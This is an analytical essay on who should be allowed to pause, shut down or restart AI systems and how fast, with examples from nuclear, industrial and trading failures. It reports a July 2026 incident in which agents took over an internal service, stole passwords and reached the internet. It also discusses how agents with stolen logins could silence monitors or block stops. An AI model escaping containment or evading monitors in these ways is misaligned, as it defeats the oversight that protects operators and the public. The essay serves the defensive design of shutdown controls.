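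The two-person rule for biometric matches fits its purpose because the organisation must take no action until both people confirm the match. If one refuses, the organisation may lose a correct identification, but it avoids detaining or turning away someone over a match that only one person believed. The AI system keeps running during the disagreement. The stop-button provision in the same article does not require two people to agree. If a company copied the biometric rule into its shutdown procedure, a disagreement would leave a possibly dangerous system running.

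## What separate locations add, and how long agreement takes

Under a two-person rule, both people must agree before the system is shut down. Putting them in separate locations makes it harder for one attacker, fault or fire to affect both of them. It also makes agreement slower, and the system keeps running in the meantime.

### What separation protects against

An intruder who can force one operator to approve a shutdown can usually force the colleague beside her to approve it too. A manager who dreads an outage can also put pressure on both of them when they are in the same room. A colleague in another office is out of the intruder's reach and under less pressure from the manager. But he can't see what is happening in the first office, so the operator needs a way to warn him, such as an agreed phrase that sounds like ordinary conversation.

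A second location can also limit what an attacker gains by taking over one room or account. This matters when operators are trying to stop software that can steal passwords, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, because an agent with an operator's login might be able to refuse a stop in her name. The second location gives little protection if both people approve requests through the same chat program, using accounts that one administrator can reset.

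The authorisation rule determines whether separate locations help during a fire or power cut. Suppose each site loses its connection to the AI system for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours, and that outages at different sites are independent.

| Rule | Hours a year without enough people to order a stop: everyone at one site | Each person at a different site |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person | 88 | 174 |
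| Either-person | 88 | less than 1 |
| Two-of-three | 88 | 3 |

Under the two-person rule, separating the operators nearly doubles the hours in which nobody can order a stop, because an outage at either site prevents agreement. A company that spreads out its operators to survive a fire gains nothing unless those at the remaining sites can act without the others.

### Separate rooms with the same data

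Placing two operators in separate rooms does not protect against a misleading display if both see the same one. If convincing display errors caused 9 of the single operator's 18 false shutdowns a year, two people reading that display in different cities would probably still agree to all 9.

Separate locations make it harder for one person's reaction to influence the other, which may prevent some shared misreadings. But the company still has to give the second site different data, such as the network provider's record of where the agent sent files. Then an agent that altered its own log would mislead only the operator.

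Moving the second person to another site can also remove useful context. The two officers in Hawaii who recognised the drill had heard the original call. A colleague at another site therefore needs the original alert and everything the operator has seen, not just a request for approval.

### How long people take to answer

Suppose that each person takes an average of 5 minutes to answer a page, and that these times follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones become steadily rarer. The chance that one person has answered within *t* minutes is then

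*F* = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/5</sup>.

If people respond independently, the chance that two people have both answered is *F*². The chance that at least one of them has is 1 − (1 − *F*)², and the chance that at least two of three have is 3*F*² − 2*F*³. The table gives the average wait and the 95th percentile, the time within which enough people answer on 19 occasions in 20. The last two columns assume that each person has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, perhaps because they are on a flight or asleep with the phone on silent.

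| Rule | Average wait (minutes) | 95th percentile (minutes) | Enough people answer within 15 minutes | Enough people never answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | 15 | 86% | 10% |
| Two-person, both paged together | 7.5 | 18.4 | 73% | 19% |
| Two-person, second paged after the first answers | 10 | 23.7 | 65% | 19% |
| Either-person | 2.5 | 7.5 | 98% | 1% |
| Two-of-three, all paged together | 4.2 | 10 | 94% | 2.8% |

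When the company pages two people together, the first answer takes 2.5 minutes on average, because either person may give it. The second takes another 5 minutes. With three people, the first answer takes an average of 1.7 minutes and the second takes another 2.5, for a total of 4.2 minutes. The two-of-three rule is therefore slightly faster than relying on one person, even though it needs two answers.

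The last column matches the earlier rates of missed emergencies because an unreachable person has the same effect as one who wrongly refuses. Together, the two problems cause more misses than either does alone. If each person is unreachable 10 per cent of the time and would wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the time when reached, the two-person rule misses about 34 per cent of the emergencies that raise an alert. One person deciding alone misses 19 per cent, and the either-person rule misses about 4 per cent.

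Real waits could be longer than these. Under an exponential distribution, someone who has not answered after 20 minutes will take another 5 minutes on average, but a person who has been silent that long is probably asleep. A phone network failure or a public holiday could also make several people unreachable at once. The company's software should call someone else if a person has not answered within a few minutes.

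A larger roster shortens the wait. If a company paged six people together and agreement from any two was enough, the average wait would be 1.8 minutes. But every false alert would also wake all six. At one false alert a day, each person would receive 365 a year, and alert fatigue could soon make all of them slower to answer.

### The time to examine the evidence

The operators also need time to work out what is happening. Suppose each person takes 10 minutes to examine the evidence. One person then needs an average of 15 minutes from page to decision, and two people paged at the same time need 17.5. If the first operator finishes her diagnosis before paging a colleague, who then examines the evidence afresh, the two of them need 30 minutes. If she gave him a two-minute summary instead, the total would fall to 22 minutes, but he would be judging her account of the evidence.

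Checking identity takes longer, because a colleague in another city can't see who is calling and has to ring back on a known number. The incident may also interfere with the call. A company whose approval system runs on the same network as its agents needs another way for operators to reach each other, and the operators should practise using it.

The delay can cancel much of the benefit of a second opinion. In the earlier example, an emergency that did \$1 billion of damage evenly over ten hours cost about \$1.7 million a minute, so taking 30 minutes to decide instead of 15 would add \$25 million. The two-person rule saved about \$17 million a year by reducing false shutdowns, but with one emergency a year, the extra delay would cost about \$14 million a year on average, after allowing for emergencies that nobody stops. Paging both people at once would reduce that cost to about \$2 million,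 but the second person would then spend about 60 hours a year reading alerts instead of 3.

Even 30 minutes is short compared with the five and a half hours between OpenAI's third alert and its first stops on 19 July 2026. A company that speeds up only the approval may still have most of its delay.

### How missile crews launch and cancel

The crews of America's land-based nuclear missiles are a well-known example of people in separate places who must agree. Stars and Stripes (2025) describes pairs of Air Force officers working 24-hour shifts in control centres 60 feet underground. If a launch order came, they would authenticate it and confirm each step aloud. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that officers at Delta One, a former control centre, had to turn their launch keys in unison, and that the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both.

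Turning the keys sends one "launch vote". Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that a launch takes two votes from separate crews. The National Park Service adds that the second vote could also come from an airborne command post. One crew with false information, or two officers acting together without an order, therefore could not launch immediately.

A single crew can also act to block a launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) normally required at least two control centres to monitor each missile and be able to inhibit it, meaning send a command to block its launch. A crew that saw a launch command but had not received an authenticated order had to start inhibiting it immediately, and the rules did not require the crew to wait for another crew's agreement.

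A lone launch vote also started a timer, so that other crews could notice the vote and cancel it. The minimum setting was 30 minutes for two of the weapon systems and six hours for a third. Wiese explains that several control centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, so the crews' power to inhibit was not a veto over the president.

Sources disagree about what would happen if nobody cancelled a lone vote. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the missiles would launch after about 30 minutes. Wiese quotes an officer as saying that "one crew can't launch by themselves." The 1996 rules fit Blair's account better, since crews would hardly need time to cancel a vote that could never take effect. The officer may have assumed that another crew would always cancel it. The Air Force has since replaced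 those rules, most recently with *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), and the timer settings may have changed.

Blair was writing about a failure on 23 October 2010, when a squadron in Wyoming lost communication with its 50 missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the failure affected all five of the squadron's control centres and the crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the fault. Early evidence pointed to one mechanical part in the main communications system. An Air Force spokesman said the public was never in danger (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*).

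Blair disagreed because the outage had lasted longer than the timer. If someone had sent an illicit launch command just before the outage, the crews could not have cancelled the command in time. Security teams could have disabled the missiles by hand, but not all 50 within half an hour. Nobody had sent such a command, but five separate control centres had simultaneously lost the ability to cancel a launch because they depended on the same network.

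The 1996 rules covered the case where only one control centre could still monitor and inhibit a missile. Both officers there had to stay awake, though normally one could sleep on duty. Except at higher states of readiness, their launch panel could hold only the code for inhibiting a launch, so they could cancel a launch but not start one.

Having two people on duty does not ensure that both are checking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two occasions on which a crew deliberately left the control centre's blast door open while one officer slept, although the rules required both to be awake whenever it was open.

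Requiring two votes protects against an accidental or unauthorised launch. If the crews fail to agree, the missiles stay in their silos, which is safe unless the president has ordered a launch. If people fail to agree on an emergency stop, however, the dangerous activity continues. A shutdown is therefore more like the command to inhibit a launch, which a single crew had to send without delay. A company would be copying the launch procedure if it cited missile crews to justify a two-person rule for shutdowns.

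The comparison is imperfect because a missile crew has a clear test, whether or not it has received an authenticated order, while an AI operator has to interpret ambiguous logs. A false shutdown can also disrupt thousands of customers, whereas wrongly inhibiting a missile in peacetime does not disrupt anyone's work.

### Standards for dual authorisation and emergency stops

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* describes dual authorisation, in which a command takes effect only after two authorised people approve it. Each organisation chooses which commands need this. NIST presents it as a defence against insiders who misuse their access, and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Its text on dual authorisation does not mention separate locations.

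NIST also advises organisations to "consider the risk" of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. An earlier version, reproduced in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, was firmer and said organisations "do not require" dual authorisation in such cases. An American defence guide reproduced by STIG Viewer (2013) said they should not use it when safety requires an immediate response, because getting a second approval causes delay. Under the current wording, an AI company can decide that false shutdowns are the greater danger, but it should consider the delay before doing so.

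A company can also allow exceptions through an audited override, which another NIST control describes. It lets people in specified roles bypass an access restriction under specified conditions, such as a threat to human life, while the system records what they do. An AI company could normally require two approvals for a full shutdown but let one operator proceed alone if the second person had not answered within five minutes. Managers would review each use afterwards. They would have to avoid punishing reasonable mistakes, or operators would stop using the override.

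The U.S. Air Force requires two people to be present around nuclear weapons, but makes a similar exception when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. The exception does not extend to launching. The 1996 safety rules let a commander depart from a specific rule in an emergency, but never allowed anyone to use a nuclear weapon without an authenticated order.

Standards for factory machinery are stricter about how quickly someone must be able to stop a machine. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization, defines an emergency stop as a function that must "be initiated by a single human action" (ISO, 2006). The third edition, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), keeps that requirement. The stop must also be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. ANSI, the American standards body, lists a palm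 button, a rope and a foot pedal among suitable controls. A control that needed two people to press separate buttons would not meet the single-action requirement.

ISO 13850 also has stricter rules for ending a stop than for starting one. According to IDEC's *Intended resetting*, a manufacturer's guide that quotes the standard, a person must reset the stop deliberately, and the machine's instructions must require an inspection to find the cause before the reset.

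The standard was written for machines whose danger is often visible to the person standing beside them. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller needs no further evidence to stop the machine, and stopping it rarely cuts off thousands of customers. The standard therefore gives stronger support for letting one operator pause a single agent than for letting one shut down a whole service.

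### Knight Capital and the cost of delay

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million because of a software error that its staff took about 45 minutes to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

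A few days earlier, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held old code. When activated, that code kept buying and selling shares without checking whether it had already filled the customer's order. After the market opened at 9:30, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The loss averaged about \$10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, but it did not grow steadily, because it also depended on what the unwanted shares were worth when Knight disposed of them.

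At that average rate, a firm that waited 5 more minutes for a second person to answer would lose another \$51 million. Knight's staff were looking for the fault while the system kept trading, and they had no procedure for serious incidents. The SEC does not report that anyone there was waiting for approval.

From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight computer sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff, identifying the trading system and an error in the old code. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the problem before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened. The case shows that a correct message is of little use if nobody has the job of reading it. It is weak evidence of alert fatigue, because the SEC does not say whether earlier emails of this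 kind had been unimportant.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large and growing holding of shares as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits, so viewers had to know them already. It raised no automatic alerts, and its figures became inaccurate because it fell behind when trading was heavy. The shares were accumulating in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they had come from. A second person watching the same screen in another building would have seen the same late figures.

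In one attempted repair, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating the old code on those servers too. They had to know what was wrong with the system to repair it, but they could have disconnected it knowing only that it was buying and selling far more than it should. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

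A second person could have been more useful before the market opened. Knight did not require another technician to check the installation, and the SEC found that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. Waiting an hour for that check on the day of the installation would have done Knight very little harm.

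## Different rules for pausing, full shutdown and restart

A company can let any operator order a pause alone but require two people to agree before a full shutdown or a restart. The pause then limits the harm while the second person wakes up and reads the evidence.

### What a mixed rule gains

At the invented AI service, an operator who suspected an emergency would pause every session with outside access. By the earlier figures, this pause would cost \$100,000 if the alert were false and would prevent 90 per cent of the harm that a full shutdown would prevent. She would then call a colleague. If he also saw an emergency, they would shut down the whole service. If he disagreed, the sessions would stay paused until they found evidence that settled the question.

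The table compares this arrangement with two of the earlier rules. It uses the same error rates and again assumes that people judge independently.

| Rule | Yearly cost if a full shutdown would prevent \$1 billion of harm | Yearly cost if it would prevent \$100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two must agree to a full shutdown, no pause | \$134 million | \$14 million |
| Either of two may order a full shutdown, no pause | \$43 million | \$36 million |
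| One operator may pause, two must agree to a full shutdown | \$79 million | \$10 million |
| Either of two may pause, both must agree to a full shutdown | \$24 million | \$6 million |

The mixed rules do well because a colleague's wrong refusal no longer lets the whole emergency continue. The pause still prevents 90 per cent of the harm. The last rule takes more staff time because both people have to read every alert.

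The table leaves out delay, which also favours pausing first. In the earlier example of an emergency that did \$1 billion of damage over ten hours, pausing during the extra 15 minutes that a second person needs would prevent about \$22 million of that damage.

These results assume that the pause works. If the agents are attacking the company's own network, cutting their outside access may achieve little. If the pause prevented only half of the harm, letting one operator pause but requiring two for a full shutdown would cost \$104 million a year in the first column, compared with \$88 million for letting one person shut down the whole service.

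### False pauses and misuse

One operator would wrongly pause the sessions about 18 times a year, or about 36 times if either of two operators could order a pause. The company should expect more than this, because a pause is less disruptive than a full shutdown and so is worth ordering on weaker evidence. If colleagues get used to lifting needless pauses, they may start to approve restarts without reading the log. Alert fatigue would then cause wrong restarts as well as missed alerts.

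A malicious insider could pause the service repeatedly. A strict limit on the number of pauses would be dangerous, since a real emergency can spread to dozens of agents within an hour. It is safer for the software to notify a manager and the other operators of every pause as it happens, and for the company to let any two of them suspend the rights of anyone abusing the command.

An insider could also stop a whole service without a second person's approval by pausing each group of customers separately. To prevent this, the company can define a full shutdown by its effect, for example by requiring a second person's approval once an operator's pauses have cut off a tenth of all customers. That limit could delay the operator in a real emergency, so it needs the same audited override as the two-person rule.

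Some insiders would want a dangerous system to keep running, and so might an agent that had stolen an operator's password. Either could silence the alerts by pausing the monitor, so the pause command should not work on monitors or logs. Requiring two people for a restart also prevents one stolen login from lifting a pause.

### When one person should not order a pause

A pause does little harm only if the work can wait. If ambulance services use a model to sort emergency calls, a 20-minute pause could delay ambulances, and restarting the model would not undo the harm to patients. If a needless pause did harm equivalent to \$50 million, and a pause during a real emergency involving the model prevented a net \$100 million of harm, pausing would be worthwhile only when the chance of such an emergency exceeded one in three. A lone operator who has just woken up will seldom have evidence that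 strong.

The company could let her take a smaller step alone, such as moving the calls to human dispatchers or cutting the model's access to everything except the call system. It would have to list uses like this one in advance and test the backup. If there is no backup, changing the authorisation rule will not make the service safe to stop.

### Restarting

A two-person rule, under which both people must agree, makes them more likely to miss an emergency when deciding whether to stop a system, but less likely to restart one that is still dangerous. If each person would wrongly judge the system safe in 10 per cent of real emergencies, two people judging independently would both make that mistake in 1 per cent.

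Requiring two approvers can lengthen the interruption after a false alert, because either person can delay the restart. If the pause costs \$20,000 an hour, waiting eight hours for a second approver costs \$160,000. That loss is small compared with the harm of restarting the system during a real emergency. At least one approver should be someone who did not order the pause, since the operator who ordered it may want to prove she was right or to end an embarrassing outage quickly.

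Two approvers could still overlook a remaining risk when they authorise a restart. OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July 2026, after staff had repaired the internal software service that agents had taken over. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. If a second approver had asked whether staff had repaired the known flaw, the answer would have been yes. A more useful question would have been what the agents had been trying to do, and what else might let them do it.

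According to TechSpot, the company decided in August that much of the work involving its Astra model would stay suspended until it met technical requirements for isolation from other systems and the network, reduced privileges, security logging and simulated attacks. A checklist like this gives approvers specific conditions to verify. Simulated attacks may also reveal flaws that nobody thought to put on the list.

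### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started fires that killed 167 people. Pipelines joined Piper to other platforms, including Tartan and Claymore, and these kept producing while Piper burned. Lord Cullen led the official inquiry, and HSE's *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* lists its two volumes.

According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the gas line from Tartan ruptured about 20 minutes after the first explosion and began releasing about 3 tonnes of gas a second. A second gas line ruptured half an hour later, and the line to Claymore ruptured half an hour after that.

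The neighbouring platforms could stop without Piper's agreement. According to BTW Media, a secondary source, each platform's operators controlled their own production, and Piper's manager had no direct control over them. But the first explosions had cut communications between the platforms. The blog moonmetrix says this delayed the shutdowns, particularly on Claymore and Tartan, and that oil kept flowing for about an hour into a pipeline they shared with Piper.

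According to the same account, stopping the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. Releasing the pressure in the gas lines sooner would almost certainly not have helped, because the other platforms could not have burned off enough gas in time. An earlier stop might therefore have reduced the fire without preventing the ruptures that made it much worse.

Each platform could already stop by itself, so giving one person the power to pause would not have solved this problem. The managers needed a rule for what to do when a neighbouring platform was on fire and did not answer. It could have required them to stop sending oil after a few minutes of silence and to resume only after making contact. This is a default on timeout, with the timer starting when contact is lost rather than when an alert arrives.

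Stopping could be expensive even on an ordinary day. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* notes that if Piper lost both of its condensate pumps, which returned liquids to the oil export line, all three platforms would have to shut down. AI companies that pass work to one another's agents depend on each other in a similar way. A company could stop accepting requests from a partner that had reported a security incident and then gone silent. It should not pause after every lost connection, because ordinary network faults would then cause many needless pauses.

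### Deepwater Horizon

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of a well on the evening of 20 April 2010. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig's emergency disconnect system was meant to seal the well and release the rig from it, cutting off the fuel for the fire.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* found confusion over who could order the rig disconnected from the well. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the master, or captain, was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. A clerical error by the country that registered the rig had allowed this divided command. When the explosions began, authority did not pass to the master at once. He asked the manager for permission to disconnect, unaware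 that he could order it himself.

In testimony reported by the Los Angeles Times (2010), Daun Winslow, a senior official at the rig's owner, Transocean, recalled the master asking whether they could or should disconnect. The manager agreed that they must, but the explosion had injured him and he had difficulty seeing and hearing. A subsea engineer said he had already tried. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reports that a company witness accepted that a bad handover of command could cause confusion, and said the company had no written policy on the matter.

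Asking permission probably did not change the outcome, because the engineer did not wait for it and the equipment had failed. The control panel appeared to work normally, but he concluded that the signal never left it. A working disconnection could still have cut off the fire's fuel, but it would have come too late to prevent the first explosion. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that gas was already above the blowout preventer, the device for sealing the well, when the crew activated it.

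The rig's engines are a better test of a one-person rule. Several gas alarms sounded on the bridge, where the crew could have shut down the engines by hand, but nobody did. The crew had no training or procedure for when to do it, and the US Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have avoided or delayed the explosions in the engine area.

gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, a commentary in the shipping trade press, replies that shutting down the engines may not have seemed logical while the rig was still attached to the well. It would probably have further damaged the pipe to the well and cut off some emergency systems, including the fire pump. If stopping one system disables another that people need in an emergency, the procedure has to give the order of the steps as well as the name of the person who may take them.

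False alarms had also weakened the rig's defences before that night. The crew routinely set some gas detectors to report to the control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people. They had also bypassed a system that would automatically cut electrical power if certain ventilation safeguards failed. The chief electrician had heard it had been off for five years. An AI company that silences a noisy monitor overnight can disable its shutdown rule in the same way, because an operator who receives no alert will not pause anything.

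### The authority of reactor operators

Nuclear plants give their operators clearer authority. Under the Department of Energy's guidance for its own nuclear facilities, *Authority to Operate Equipment* (1993), operators in an emergency take, without prior approval, the immediate actions needed for the safety of people and the plant, then promptly tell their supervisors. The passage does not mention tripping the reactor (rapidly inserting control rods to stop the nuclear chain reaction), but a trip needed for safety fits the description.

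Under the same guidance, control room supervisors should not operate equipment themselves. One reason, according to a plant's letter published by the American nuclear regulator (NRC, 1994), is that the shift supervisor must keep the broadest view of the plant and so should not become totally involved in any single operation. An AI company could divide the work in the same way, with one person ordering the pause while another follows everything else the agents are doing.

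American rules require more approval when an action breaks the plant's usual limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, which cover one category of reactor licence, staff may depart from a licence condition in an emergency if they must do so immediately to protect public safety and no adequate permitted action is apparent. At least one suitably licensed operator, in many plants a senior one, must approve the departure beforehand, but the rule does not require a second approval.

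Authority helps only if people know they have it, and the master of the Deepwater Horizon did not know he had it. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, says operating staff must clearly understand their authority for a plant to run safely, and it advises plants to document the arrangements formally.

Shift managers also limit their own discretion in advance. *At the Nuclear Power Station*, a study of a site with two reactors, describes how managers first followed the operating instructions and then drew "a line in the sand" when a problem was developing. Setting this limit early spares them from choosing it when the pressure to keep generating is greatest.

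Reactor operators have help that an AI operator lacks. The Department of Energy's guidance calls for at least four licensed people on each unit at all times, two of them senior. Automatic systems also do much of the stopping. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* explains that a reactor automatically reduces its power in response to some disturbances, and that the protection system trips it if this fails or if the disturbance is of another kind. Reactor operators also work from instruments with written limits rather than ambiguous logs. Nuclear practice, like the emergency-stop standard for machinery, therefore gives stronger support for letting one operator order a pause than for letting one operator order a full shutdown.

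### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August 2026 report describes two separate 30-minute limits. First, when monitoring reveals concerning activity, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The second limit applies to the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages staff at any hour for these alerts, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

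Together, the limits allow an hour between discovering the activity and deciding to pause it. The time to stop starts with the alert, so it would exclude the first half of that hour. It would include any time needed to carry out the pause, which the rule does not limit.

When the evidence is unclear, the rule requires staff to have a reason to let a system run, whereas operators ordinarily need a reason to stop one. It would have applied to the alert on 19 July only if OpenAI had counted that alert among the most severe. In that case, it would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC, about two hours before the agents were reading stored passwords. The first stops actually came five and a half hours after the alert.

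It is less clear whether the new rule would have required a pause after the alert of 27 June. Staff correctly traced the scanning to an evaluation and let it continue. If "false positive" means that the reported activity did not happen, the rule would have required a pause, because the scanning was real. If it means that the activity was not dangerous, staff could have dismissed the alert without breaking the rule. A company that copies OpenAI's wording should define the term.

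The length of the deadline determines how many false pauses the rule causes. Suppose the invented service adopts a similar rule for its one false alert a day. Staff take an average of 5 minutes to answer and another 10 to clear a false alert, and both times follow exponential distributions. In a real emergency they remain unsure and pause at the deadline.

| Deadline | False alerts not cleared in time | False pauses a year | Damage before the pause in a real emergency |
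|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40% | 145 | \$25 million |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 35 | \$50 million |
| 60 minutes | 0.5% | 2 | \$100 million |

If each false pause costs \$100,000, and the monitor has a 70 per cent chance of catching the one emergency expected each year, the three deadlines would cost about \$32 million, \$39 million and \$70 million a year. The shortest deadline is the cheapest if customers tolerate a pause every two or three days. However, it is also the one under which tired staff would be most tempted to call an alert false just before time runs out.

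A rule that depends on staff fails if nobody responds to the page. OpenAI is therefore working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations automatically when paged staff do not respond within "a short period of time", which it does not specify. Under this plan, a false alert would terminate a run whenever staff missed the page. If one person is on call and is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, a monitor with one false alert a day would needlessly terminate about 37 runs a year. With two people on call, either of whom could respond, the number would fall to about 4.

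The timer should stop only when someone records a decision, not when someone presses "acknowledge". If the software allows it, an automatic pause that keeps unsaved work would be better than termination. An evaluation is at least a suitable place to start, since the company can usually rerun it and no customer depends on it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company's end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, although people make the decision for now. Removing people would save the time they take to answer and investigate. But if every severe alert caused a stop, there would be as many false shutdowns as false severe alerts, because nobody would be there to dismiss them. That many errors could be acceptable for pausing a single agent, but much less so for a whole service.

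The company is also building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of work, type of agent or task. In July, it took days to find every running version of the models involved, and the tools should make such searches easier. TechSpot reports that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. Monitoring is compulsory whenever Astra uses tools, and when models at or above a certain capability use tools in evaluations or one kind of training.

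OpenAI's published plan does not specify how many people must authorise a pause, how often pauses turn out to be false alarms, or how long the company takes to stop an activity after an alert. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether staff meet the 30-minute limit or how much of a burden it places on them. In a letter to the company, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that it had not released its logs of the July incident. He also said that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied in any document reports that staff disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. If those reports are true, the 30-minute limit would not address the problem, because the clock starts only when a monitor raises an alert.

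### Rules at other developers

Other developers have published less about who decides and by when. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert people. Stalling an action is a narrower default than pausing an agent, and it gives a person time to look, but it depends on the monitoring detecting the action. In ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring caught only 8 of the attacks every time and never caught half of them.

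MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the passwords and keys that the agent needs. These levels would suit a rule that lets one person halt an agent but requires two to halt an account. Axios doesn't mention a required number of authorisers or a time limit at either company.

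Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web. That power may be of little use against a model that is still being tested. OpenAI says the model behind most of the July attack was internal and never on the market.

### Testing the rule

A test should begin with an alert and end when the activity has stopped everywhere. The company could run a harmless agent that sends dummy files to one of the company's own outside servers. The operator would pass only when files stopped arriving. A green light on her screen would not be enough, because the Deepwater Horizon's control panel seemed to show that the disconnection was working when it was not.

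Testing one part of a system can miss a fault further along. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports Cullen's finding that scale would have blocked many of Piper Alpha's water sprays even if the firefighting system had come on. A test that ended when the pumps started would have missed the blockage. OpenAI's planned automatic probes, which will regularly check whether its controls work, could find similar faults in software, but the company would still have to find out how its staff respond.

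The people being tested should get no warning of a drill. On the Deepwater Horizon, fire drills took place at the same time on the same day every week, and drilling staff were excused. The US Coast Guard suggested in its report that this routine may have led to complacency, and recommended that international rules address the randomness of emergency drills. An AI company can choose drill times by lottery, including nights and public holidays. The Hawaii missile alert showed that a supervisor who knows about the drill must be present.

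Four kinds of test would cover most of the mixed rule:

- **Planted alerts.** The company inserts a realistic false alert among the ordinary ones and records who opens it, what they check and what they conclude. One a month adds about 8 per cent to the load of a team that receives three pages a week.
- **Out-of-hours call-outs.** Staff receive a page at night and must log in and halt a test agent. This can reveal an expired password or a phone that silences unknown callers.
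- **An unreachable second authoriser.** The second person agrees beforehand not to answer, and the operator does not know. She should pause the agent alone, then call the next person on the list. If she waits for an answer before pausing, she may not know that she has the authority to act.
- **A faulty restart.** Two approvers receive a request to restart a test system that still has a serious fault. They should find it and refuse.

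The company should also log every real pause, with the times of the alert, the decision, the confirmed stop and the restart. Each entry should include the pause's scope and cost, the evidence for it and whether there was an emergency. The company can calculate a false-pause rate from the log, but the log won't include emergencies that operators dismissed, so someone should re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts. As with the audited override, managers should not use the log to punish reasonable mistakes.

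A clean record can be weak evidence. Let *q* be the chance that the procedure fails in any one drill. If drills are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95 per cent confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*.

| Drills with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one drill a month |
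|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 2.5 years |
| 60 | about 5% | 5 years |
| 100 | about 3% | more than 8 years |
| 300 | about 1% | 25 years |

After 30 perfect drills, the procedure might still fail in as many as one in ten real emergencies. A single failure in those 30 would raise that limit to about 15 per cent. The staff and software would also change over the two and a half years of drills, so the early ones would be weak evidence about the present system. The yearly counts of false pauses are also small, so chance alone could easily explain a fall from 18 one year to 12 the next.

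A company can gather evidence faster by testing the stages separately, since it can check a stop command on a test machine hundreds of times a day. It still needs some complete drills, because the stages have to work together. If a procedure has five stages that fail independently and each works 98 per cent of the time, the whole procedure works only about 90 per cent of the time.
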